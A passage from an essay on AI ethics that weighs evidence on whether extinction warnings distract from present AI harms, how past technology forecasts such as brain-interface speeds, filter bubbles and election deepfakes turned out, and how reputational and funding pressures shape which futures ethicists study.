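| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The clearest effect is on belief in AI's power to do existential harm, which rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. That is modest, but people had read only five headlines, and the public has seen many more since 2023.

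This result gives Nordmann some support. People who read that AI might destroy humanity then thought it more capable of doing so, and critics say such warnings promote belief in AI's capability. But the headlines portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk and did not carefully set out what would follow from a capability that may never arrive. Testing Lazar's claim would require presenting people with the same scenario as an unconditional forecast, as a conditional, and as a conditional that states how likely the condition is.

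Participants in Study 2 also said how powerful they thought AI was, which bears more directly on hype. The article focuses on the distraction hypothesis and does not discuss these answers. It would be useful to know whether frightened readers think AI is more powerful in general, including at the work companies sell it to do, or just more dangerous.

#### Did the headlines distract people?

If the distraction hypothesis were true of these readers, the headlines about extinction should have lowered their concern about immediate harms. In most comparisons, concern rose slightly or changed too little to distinguish from chance. In Study 1, readers' perception of AI's capability to cause immediate harm clearly increased, possibly because a frightening story about AI made people more willing to believe other bad things about it.

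The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2. Critics had predicted this pattern, since a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and it did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every statement in a category instead of one chosen at random, as in Study 2. The fall was probably due to chance, but it is worth testing again.

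People in all groups worried more about immediate harms from AI than existential ones. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Reading about extinction did not reverse this order.

The claim in the article's title, that such narratives "do not distract", is stronger than the finding in its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

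### Budgets, laws and campaigns

Ratings of concern do not measure how people divide limited money, and larger samples would not change that. A person can give two problems higher scores at once, but a foundation cannot give both a larger share of its budget. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a foundation splits $10 million equally between present and future harms of AI. After a year of warnings about extinction, its director's concern about present harms rises from 6 to 7 out of 10, and her concern about future harms rises from 6 to 9. She then gives $4 million to work on present harms and $6 million to work on future harms. Her survey answers would count against the distraction hypothesis because her concern about present harms rose, even though the groups working on those harms lost $1 million.

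The same goes for a legislative committee with time for one bill, or a doctoral student with one thesis to write. Nordmann meant this kind of attention when he claimed that ethical concern is scarce. An experiment in which members of the public read five headlines once cannot show how the debate affects people like these, who may follow it for years and whose colleagues and funders follow it too.

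Swoboda and colleagues cite figures from 2023 showing that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding. In August, three months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million for two years, compared with $1 million for three years in its 2021 grant. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million for three years, after an earlier grant of $570,000 for five years. In November ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's present harms.

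The organisations most likely to suffer from distraction were getting more money per year than before. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, so these grants may reflect what people thought before the warnings. We also can't tell from the figures what the organisations would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. The warnings may have made foundations more interested in AI of every kind, or ChatGPT may have done that while the warnings diverted some of the extra money elsewhere.

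The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats. This explains the choice of topics, but it is a weaker answer to campaigners who had hoped to raise wrongful arrests or wage theft with the ministers there.

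Arvind Narayanan had once accepted the distraction argument. After Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in people's opinions, which the experiments tested, from distraction in the coalitions that lobby governments, and he thought the second kind had not happened either. He said that since Biden's order, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he is skeptical of forecasts of doom.

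#### What moves people to act

If warnings of extinction capture the public's attention, they should do well against other messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

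Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though adults aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite the famous 2023 statements warning of it. Searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero after those warnings, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

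Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and campaigning and want the public to demand regulation. They also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. However, their method only ranks messages against one another, so the theme that comes last may still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction.

They explain the failure partly by people's tendency to push away reminders of death. This seems to conflict with Szpunar and Schacter's finding that unpleasant events become more plausible each time people imagine them. But the students in Boston were told to imagine the events, whereas someone who sees a headline about extinction can ignore it. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read their headlines as part of a survey, and their beliefs shifted. Perhaps warnings raise belief among people who read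 them, but most people don't read them.

The poll is also from 2025, so the public's response may have changed since. Jacob Coxon's warnings when he left Anthropic in September 2026 prompted legislators of both parties to call for new rules within two days. One dramatic resignation differs from a line of text in a poll, but it shows that talk of catastrophe can sometimes produce political action quickly.

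The poll is weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis, because a theme that people find less compelling than jobs or children is unlikely to draw attention away from those subjects. It tells us much less about hype, because Trippenbach and colleagues asked members of the public what would make them act, and investors read the same message for a different purpose.

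## How past forecasts of technology's effects turned out

If warnings make people believe in a technology's power, it matters how often those warnings come true. A forecast about a new technology usually makes one claim about what the technology will be able to do and another about how that will affect society, and the two need to be judged separately. For example, someone who predicted in 2017 that software would soon make convincing fake videos of politicians and that elections would collapse as a result was right about the videos but has so far been wrong about the elections.

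Scoring predictions of a technology's properties separately from predictions of its social effects also helps to test technological determinism. If the properties were enough to predict the effects, forecasters who got the properties right would usually get the effects right too.

### The futures Nordmann called incredible

In 2007 Nordmann listed technologies he thought ethicists were wrongly treating as on their way. The table shows four of them, with the conclusions people were drawing at the time.

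| Imagined capability | Date given | State in December 2026 | What people thought would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinite life extension | None | Not achieved | Opposing the research would amount to murder |
| Molecular manufacturing | About 2027 to 2057 | Not achieved | Abundance would force societies to reorganize their economies |
| Brain interfaces as fast as speech | 2020 | A third to a half of the speed of speech | Machines would read people's minds |
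| Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | Ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others | Criminal law would have to hold machines responsible |

Life extension has made little progress. The longest verified life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the countries where people live longest. A breakthrough could still change this. The boldest promises had no date, so nobody can say they have failed. The forecast for molecular manufacturing runs to 2057, so it can't be called a failure yet either.

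Nordmann's judgement looks worst on machine intelligence. He could fairly reply that he was judging the evidence available in 2007, and that the forecasts that proved right were lucky guesses. But people who followed his advice would have lost years in which they could have prepared.

The legal forecast has been less accurate than the technical one. Courts have not begun to treat AI agents as responsible persons. In the Perplexity case, the appeals judges attributed the shopping assistant's access to its user.

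Nordmann made a forecast of his own in a footnote, where he expected companies to improve data gloves, which track hand movements, long before anyone could contemplate a useful brain implant. He thought that invasive enhancement looked "doomed from the start". He has been right so far about healthy people, but implants have become very useful for paralysed people.

### Brain interfaces at the speed of speech

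The forecast about brain interfaces is the easiest to check because it had a number and a date. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on devices that let immobilized patients spell out words through concentration. In 2002 patients could send 2 bits a minute. By 2006 they could send 40, which Nordmann equates with five letters, or about one word. According to the minutes, at "a similar rate of progress" patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020.

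A similar rate could mean that patients' speed rises by the same amount every year. It had risen by (40 − 2) / 4 = 9.5 bits a minute each year, so by 2020 it would reach 40 + (14 × 9.5) = 173 bits a minute, or about four words at five letters a word and eight bits a letter. A similar rate could also mean that the speed keeps multiplying by the same factor. It had risen 20-fold in four years, and 2020 was 14 years, or 3.5 four-year periods, away, so it would reach 40 × 20³·⁵, or about 1.4 million bits a minute. People speak at about 160 words, or 6,400 bits, a minute.

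With linear growth, patients would need about 670 years to communicate as fast as people talk. With compound growth, they would have reached that speed in late 2012 rather than 2020, and by 2020 they would have been communicating at more than 200 times that speed.

The date does fit another assumption, that speed doubles every two years, as in Moore's law. At that rate, 40 bits a minute becomes 5,120 bits a minute, or 128 words, in 2020. Nordmann suspected that the participants had Moore's law in mind, and this calculation supports his suspicion, although the minutes do not show how they arrived at the date.

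The starting figure is doubtful too. *Brain–computer interfaces for communication and control* (Wolpaw et al., 2002) reports that the best interfaces of that year reached 10 to 25 bits a minute. If the starting speed was 25, it rose only 1.6-fold by 2006, and continued growth at that rate would give about 207 bits, or five words, a minute in 2020. The two starting figures probably describe different devices and patients. Still, a forecaster who chose the higher one would have made a far better prediction with the same method.

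#### What the implants achieved

By 2020 the best published speed for typing with a brain implant was about eight words a minute, roughly a twentieth of the speed of speech. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017) reported it. Three participants moved a cursor over an on-screen keyboard using electrodes placed in the part of the brain that controls the hand. The fastest typed 39.2 correct characters a minute.

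Speeds then rose quickly because researchers changed what they decoded. One paralysed man reached 18 words a minute by imagining he was writing with a pen, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. Researchers then turned to speech. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. As she tried to speak, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound she was attempting, and a language model worked out the most likely words. She reached 62 words a minute, but the system got almost one word in four wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

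Another team reached 78 words a minute in the same year, with a vocabulary of 1,024 words (*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*) and an error rate of 25% (*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*).

The table compares these results, in words a minute, with what each kind of growth from the 2006 figure would have produced.

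| Year | Linear growth | Doubling every two years | Compound growth at the 2002–2006 rate | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 | 45 | 3,800 | 8, typing with a cursor |
| 2021 | 5 | 180 | 76,000 | 18, imagined handwriting |
| 2023 | 5 | 360 | 340,000 | 62 and 78, attempted speech |
| 2026 | 6 | 1,000 | 3.2 million | 56, attempted speech at home |

The 2026 result is slower than the record but more impressive. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with ALS who used his implant at home, without researchers present, for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated 183,060 sentences and kept a full-time job. The system got 53% of the sentences completely right at the first attempt, and he corrected another 13% himself. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen,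 the system got more than 99% of words right at 31 words a minute when he tried to voice them, and 96.5% right at 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, has announced a speed of 75 words a minute with 5.8% of words wrong, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The result comes from one participant's first week, and the company has not published a full paper.

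Assuming straight-line growth gave the best forecasts until 2020 but poor ones afterwards. Nobody could have predicted the use of imagined handwriting or attempted speech by extending any curve for spelling devices. A forecaster would have needed to know which other brain signals researchers might learn to use.

#### Attempted speech and private thoughts

These implants decode attempted speech. Users try to move their mouths, and the electrodes record the signals that would normally direct the muscles. Nordmann insisted that no existing trend led from steering a device by concentration to communicating thoughts, and he has mostly been right about this.

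In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested how far inner speech and attempted speech overlap in the brain activity of four people with implants. When the participants imagined saying words without trying to move, their brain activity resembled that of attempted speech but was weaker. Two of them imagined whole sentences on request, and the system decoding their brain activity got between 26% and 54% of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. When participants thought freely, for instance about a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish.

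The worry about privacy had some basis, however. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without being told to count in words, the numbers the system decoded tended to rise as they went along. A decoder that Kunz and colleagues had trained only on attempted speech also did better than chance on imagined speech.

The researchers then developed two safeguards. One trains the decoder to ignore inner speech, and the other keeps the system locked until the user imagines a particular keyword. They did this while very few people had such implants, which is when anticipatory ethicists want problems addressed. They measured an existing device, as Nordmann would have wished, but they asked a question he had thought premature.

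### Three forecasts about politics

#### Filter bubbles

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalized search results and news feeds would isolate people among information they found agreeable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had raised a similar fear in *Republic.com* (2001), before Facebook existed. They were right about what the technology would be able to do, since software now chooses much of what people see online.

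The social effects have been harder to find. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median American user got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources. Around the 2020 election, the researchers reduced such content by about a third for thousands of users over three months. They found no measurable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one did not significantly change polarization either.

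One reason for the gap is that politics makes up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user sees there. People also choose many of their own sources and hear about politics from television, relatives and colleagues. A forecaster who looked only at the software would have missed these factors.

These experiments could not detect a slow change in society as a whole, though, because they lasted only three months and changed only the participants' feeds. Meta also changed its usual algorithm around the election to limit misinformation, which complicates the comparison with a chronological feed.

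Later evidence suggests that hostile posts in a feed can affect users' attitudes. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed how prominently about 1,250 users of X saw posts expressing hostility to political opponents. After ten days, the users' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. The hostility of posts may matter more than whether people still hear from their opponents, which was Pariser's concern.

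#### Microtargeted advertising

After the 2016 American election, many people believed that campaigns could use personal data to find each voter's psychological weak spots. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had boasted of doing so. In 2020 Shoshana Zuboff, who studies what she calls surveillance capitalism, wrote a New York Times article titled *You Are Now Remotely Controlled*.

Voters are hard to persuade by any means. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero. Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer.

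Targeting can still help a little. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested policy advertisements in advance and used machine learning to match them to people. In one study, this targeting worked at least 70% better on average than other strategies, though mainly for one of two policies. Matching on more than one characteristic, such as age and party together, did not help further, so a campaign would hardly need a detailed psychological profile.

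A test using AI also failed to support the original forecast. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, with or without using their personal data. The tailored messages raised agreement by 4.8 percentage points and the general ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

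Those who forecast that targeted advertising would allow remote control of people's behavior had largely believed its sellers' claims, so this is also a case of criti-hype. The forecast failed because it treated the amount of data as a measure of influence. The evidence against the forecast does not excuse companies for collecting the data, since people can object to that even if the advertisements do not work.

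#### Synthetic media and elections

In *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner warned that AI-generated content could undermine representation, accountability and trust. In January 2024, with dozens of countries about to hold elections, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

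Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call from an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind it $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. The call closely resembles Diakopoulos and Johnson's 2019 story about a fake Al Sharpton. In both, someone imitates a trusted voice to keep people from voting, so the story had prepared its readers for this kind of deception.

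The predicted wider collapse did not happen. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some were satire, for example, and in one a politician used AI to speak to voters in other languages. For most of the deceptive ones, they thought someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. Meta announced that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated. The company has an interest in reporting a low figure, and neither count includes fakes that spread only in private messages.

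The forecasts were wrong mainly about the demand for realistic fakes. People who want to believe something bad about a politician rarely need a realistic video, and a mislabelled old photograph will do. Cheaper production therefore has less effect than the quality of the fakes would suggest.

By 2026, political parties had begun using deepfakes openly. In October 2025, the US Senate Republicans' campaign organization published a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer speaking words that the real Schumer had given only to a print journalist. A few days before Ireland's presidential election that same month, a fake news bulletin announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, but she won with 63% of the vote.

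Researchers have also found that AI persuades better in conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with chatbots. Training a chatbot to persuade, or telling it to supply many facts, increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the person did. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The danger may therefore lie in chatbots rather than in fake videos. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, and a campaign would first have to get voters to do so.

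The two-year period covered by the World Economic Forum's forecast ended in January 2026, but the forecast was a ranking by severity and had no criterion for being wrong. It is too early to know how synthetic media affected turnout or votes in the American midterm elections of November 2026, because researchers often need a year or more to get the records and analyse them.

### Capability and social effect in 2026

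The gap between what AI can do and what it has done to society is now unusually wide. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the best AI models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude.

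The economy has changed much less. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom. That increase came mostly from spending on AI. He called the signs that AI was making workers more productive "debatable and not large". Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*.

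Young workers may be an exception. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier they had reported a relative decline of 13%. If the figures are comparable, the gap has grown, though other changes in the economy may explain part of it.

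A gap of this size can coexist with low unemployment. Suppose, for illustration, that these young people would normally make up 1% of the workforce. A 19% shortfall would then be 0.19% of the workforce, and would raise the unemployment rate by only about 0.2 percentage points even if everyone affected were looking for work. The rise would be smaller still because many would find other jobs or stay at university.

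These findings refute the expectation that society would change as soon as the models did. They fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of slow diffusion, but fit the early stage of a fast transformation almost as well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI's productivity gains raised national output by 0.1% in 2024. If that effect doubled every four years, it would be 0.14% in 2026 and 0.28% in 2030. If it doubled every year, it would be 0.4% in 2026 and 6.4% in 2030. Economists would struggle to tell the two growth rates apart in 2026 but would almost certainly be able to in 2030.

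The timing also weakens the comparison. Within eight months, models went from scoring almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3 to earning most of the marks, and no employer could have reorganized around the latest models before economists collected the autumn's figures. The fair comparison is between the social effects of 2026 and the models of perhaps 2024, which were much less capable.

Following particular occupations would give better evidence. If the theory of slow diffusion is right, the delay between a model learning a task and employers changing how they staff it should stay long even as models improve. A delay that shortens with each generation of models would be evidence against the theory. The delay may be very short where a computer can check the work, as in mathematics, though few employers can check a new employee's work so easily. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in Lean,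 a language for computer-checked proofs, and the community that maintains Lean certified it the next day.

### Harms that people prevented

A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

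Someone who read this and similar research in 2018 might have expected discrimination by algorithms to be worse by now than it seems to be. Defenders of anticipatory ethics see this as evidence that the warnings worked. They say researchers limited the harm by exposing the problem early, proposing remedies and arguing against using the most biased systems.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) provide some support in *Actionable Auditing*. They retested the three companies examined in *Gender Shades* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. These companies, which had faced public criticism, now had error rates of 1.5% to 17% for this group. Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not examined, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

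Amazon and Kairos are a rough comparison group, because they sold similar products and were not part of the first round of publicity. But nobody had tested their programs in the same way at the start, so those programs may always have been worse or may have been improving too. IBM and Microsoft might also have corrected their programs without any criticism, since customers do not want software that fails on a large part of the population. The warning probably helped IBM and Microsoft improve, but the evidence does not show by how much.

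A better score does not necessarily mean less harm. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a video. That software identified individuals, while Raji and Buolamwini tested software that guesses a person's sex. Their results are therefore weak evidence about wrongful arrests, and nobody knows how many such arrests the wider debate prevented.

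When a technology does less harm than predicted, the outcome alone doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong. Suppose an ethicist warns that a hiring program will cause 1,000 unfair rejections a year, and only 200 occur. Her warning may have prevented the other 800, the company may have been about to fix the program anyway, or she may have overestimated the danger. Forecasters can exploit this uncertainty by taking credit whenever a disaster they predicted doesn't happen.

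An ethicist can make such a claim easier to check by stating in advance what she expects to happen with and without action, and by naming places where nobody is likely to act. If the harm appears only in those places, that supports her warning. This will not work for a harm that would affect everyone at once, because there would be no separate group for comparison. *Gender Shades* also had an advantage over warnings about distant technology, because it measured products already on sale and anticipated only their wider use.

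### What a fair sample would need

These cases can show how forecasts go wrong but not how often, because none of them came from a random sample. Nordmann picked forecasts he found incredible. Pariser's book and the panic over deepfakes are well known partly because researchers later reported surprising findings about them. Forecasts that came true without any fuss, such as that people would shop and bank online, now seem too obvious to count as forecasts.

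*Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (Armstrong, 2020) came closer to a fair test. Volunteers judged 105 predictions from a book Kurzweil published in 1999. They rated about a quarter true or weakly true and two thirds false or weakly false. This approach avoids picking the best or worst examples, but it covers only one unusually bold forecaster, and most of his predictions were about what machines would do rather than how they would affect society.

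A better study would start with a defined collection, such as every article on the social effects of a new technology that a set of journals published between 2000 and 2010. Researchers would select articles at random before checking any outcomes. They would record each forecast's date, conditions and stated confidence, and score predictions about the technology's capability separately from predictions about its social effect. If a forecast's condition never came about, they would set the forecast aside instead of marking it wrong. To judge whether the forecasters had any skill, the researchers would compare their accuracy with that of a simple prediction that little would change.

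Researchers scoring past forecasts would have to exclude many made by ethicists, because claims such as "could threaten democracy" give no date or threshold. They should report how many they exclude, since having claims that nobody can score is itself a problem for a field. They would also need to start from what happened and check whether anyone forecast it, because a sample of forecasts would miss developments that nobody foresaw, such as the number of people who befriended chatbots.

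## How the objections affect which futures ethicists study

A philosopher who wants to write about a society without paid work can expect some colleagues to say that she is helping AI companies advertise, and others to say that she can't infer a whole society from what a machine can do. These objections might lead her to pick a safer topic even if they are wrong. If enough ethicists do the same, the objections will affect which futures the field studies before anyone has determined whether they are right.

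But ethicists also choose topics to suit reviewers and funders, and these pressures do not all push the same way.

### Reputation, peer review and money

Ethicists can most easily avoid the charge of hype by writing only about products that people already use. They can also avoid it by predicting disaster. In his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Lazar suspects that some ethicists overcompensate in this way, because nobody will think they are promoting AI if they predict that it will be disastrous.

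Both responses neglect futures in which AI changes society irreversibly without killing everyone. Lazar, citing a 2023 article in Science that he wrote with the sociologist Alondra Nelson, complains that ethicists who study only the worst outcomes offer no guidance for these futures, which he thinks are much more likely. If AI agents come to do most buying and selling, far faster than people can follow, he expects new forms of money, markets and even language to emerge to suit them. People could all survive this change without knowing how to undo it.

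Ethicists' training may explain this gap better than fear for their reputations does. Lazar also observes that moral and political philosophers have spent decades attacking grand theories of society. Someone with that training would hesitate to describe a world without jobs even if nobody had ever accused her of hype.

A different pressure may discourage ethicists from studying beneficial uses of AI, if Lazar is right that reviewers are easier on speculative warnings than on speculative proposals. He says reviewers would be unlikely to ask an author to prove that a system is dangerous by building it first. He gives no data, but he may be speaking from experience, since in 2024 he and several colleagues wrote a moral case for letting AI agents recommend what people see online.

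At least one paper warning about AI also had trouble getting published. *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (2025), which accuses large AI companies of worsening ecological and political crises, mentions that earlier versions were rejected three times. Journals and conferences reject papers for many reasons, but this paper's criticism of its own profession may have contributed.

The best evidence on how the literature balances harms and benefits comes from Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), a review of 179 documents. He found that the literature gave harms much more weight than benefits, and sometimes considered only harms. This fits Lazar's claim, but the sample included preprints, which authors can post without a reviewer's approval, so at least some of the imbalance probably begins with the authors. Editors could test whether reviewers account for the rest by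 sending them two equally speculative papers about the same imaginary system, one describing a harm and the other a benefit.

A double standard for proposals and warnings is fair up to a point. Reviewers might defend it by saying that someone who proposes a useful system has to show that it would work, while someone who warns of harm need only show that something could go wrong. But a mistaken warning also does harm if it stops people from building something that would have helped them.

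Money seems to draw researchers towards whatever is new. In the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, the education researcher Neil Selwyn summarizes a 2024 essay in which Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", complained that many scholars publicly deplore the harm technology does and then study technologies that barely exist. Hyped subjects are more stimulating, and they quickly bring citations, book contracts and grants.

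Selwyn admits that he too is tempted to write about cameras that read pupils' emotions without checking how many schools have them. Hardly any do. During the pandemic, software that watches students sit exams at home prompted many articles, though most universities never adopted it. Few people write about the bad software that students and teachers struggle with every day, so harms from old, unfashionable technology get left out.

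Editors and institutions can also set the questions directly. According to *Nanoethics*, an early call for papers led nanoethicists to ask whether nanotechnology needed its own branch of ethics and whether any of its ethical issues were new. Scholars who wanted to publish had a reason to look for new issues, whether or not those were the serious ones.

By contrast, the World Health Organization (WHO)'s reports on future technologies and trends focus on specific uses of AI in health care and problems such as poor data and bias. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, analysed all eight reports from 2021 to 2024 and found that superintelligence and existential risk rarely came up, and then only in introductions, where they made the exercise seem urgent. Tucker argues that the WHO controlled the process and framed the results to fit its existing policy.

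A health organization has good reason to concentrate on health care, but some distant futures would affect health care too. In countries where people get medical insurance through their jobs, the end of most paid work would be a health policy problem, and someone at the WHO might usefully study it.

### The argument over "frontier AI"

Companies and governments often call the most capable general-purpose models "frontier AI", a phrase that is recent in academic writing. In October 2023, the blog Making Science Public (2023) reported that a search of Scopus, a large database of scholarly articles, had found the phrase only nine times, first in a 2019 article about medicine.

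Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI". Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) calls the frontier a scary metaphor because, throughout American history, people took the idea of open land, free for the taking, as permission to conquer and exploit. AI companies might claim the same permission.

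The word "frontier" may also affect what people study, because it sorts technology by how advanced it is. A benefits office's twenty-year-old fraud software will never be at the frontier, even if it wrongly flags many families, so a researcher who answers only calls for work on frontier AI would never study it. But a researcher who avoids the phrase on principle still needs a name for the newest models, or she may end up not studying them. Lazar lists Helfrich's article in his references but still uses the phrase.

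People who worry about extreme risks also choose their words carefully. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, helps them pick terms without "unnecessarily negative connotations" for their audience. The advice is sensible, but it suggests they expect some listeners to dismiss them for their vocabulary alone.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that grantmakers increasingly fund AI safety, although nobody agrees on which topics it covers. A researcher can therefore make a project more attractive to funders by calling it AI safety, and anyone who counts safety papers has to decide what to include.

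Prunkl (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objects to dividing the field into near-term and long-term research. The distinction conflates four separate dimensions, and clearer terms could help people find neglected areas. Employers already use hiring software, for example, which makes it near-term, but someone it shuts out of a profession at 22 may feel the effects until she retires.

### What surveys of the literature show

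If the objections had frightened researchers away from future risks, AI safety should have stayed small. It grew enormously. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted the papers that AI conferences accepted in each year from 2020 to 2025:

| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5% of all papers) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

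Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, so the growth of safety research did not shrink its overall share. But at the machine learning and language technology conferences, ethics fell to 4.2% of papers in 2025. Papers focused on race remained at 5% to 7% of ethics research. These figures are only a rough guide to which futures people study, because much safety research aims to make today's systems reliable.

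Ethics and safety researchers also rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community and only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both. They suggest that the distraction argument is one cause, along with a complaint from engineers that calls for justice are hard to turn into software, though their data can't establish what caused the separation.

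A question that needs both kinds of researcher may therefore be studied by neither. For example, studying AI agents on shopping platforms takes somebody who understands how the agents fail and somebody else who understands how dominant companies treat their customers. Hagendorff found that the literature rarely considered agents, and that papers looking beyond programs that produce text and images often skipped to human-level AI and existential risk. He searched the literature before today's agents were on sale, so researchers have probably filled some of that gap since.

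Hagendorff also traced some popular worries to their sources. Many publications repeated that language models could help people make pathogens, but the citations led to a handful of experiments that couldn't support the fear. A topic can become fashionable this way because each author sees others taking it seriously. He also listed cyberattacks as a thinly supported risk, but Claude Mythos Preview has since shown that the lack of evidence in 2024 was not a reliable indication of the danger.

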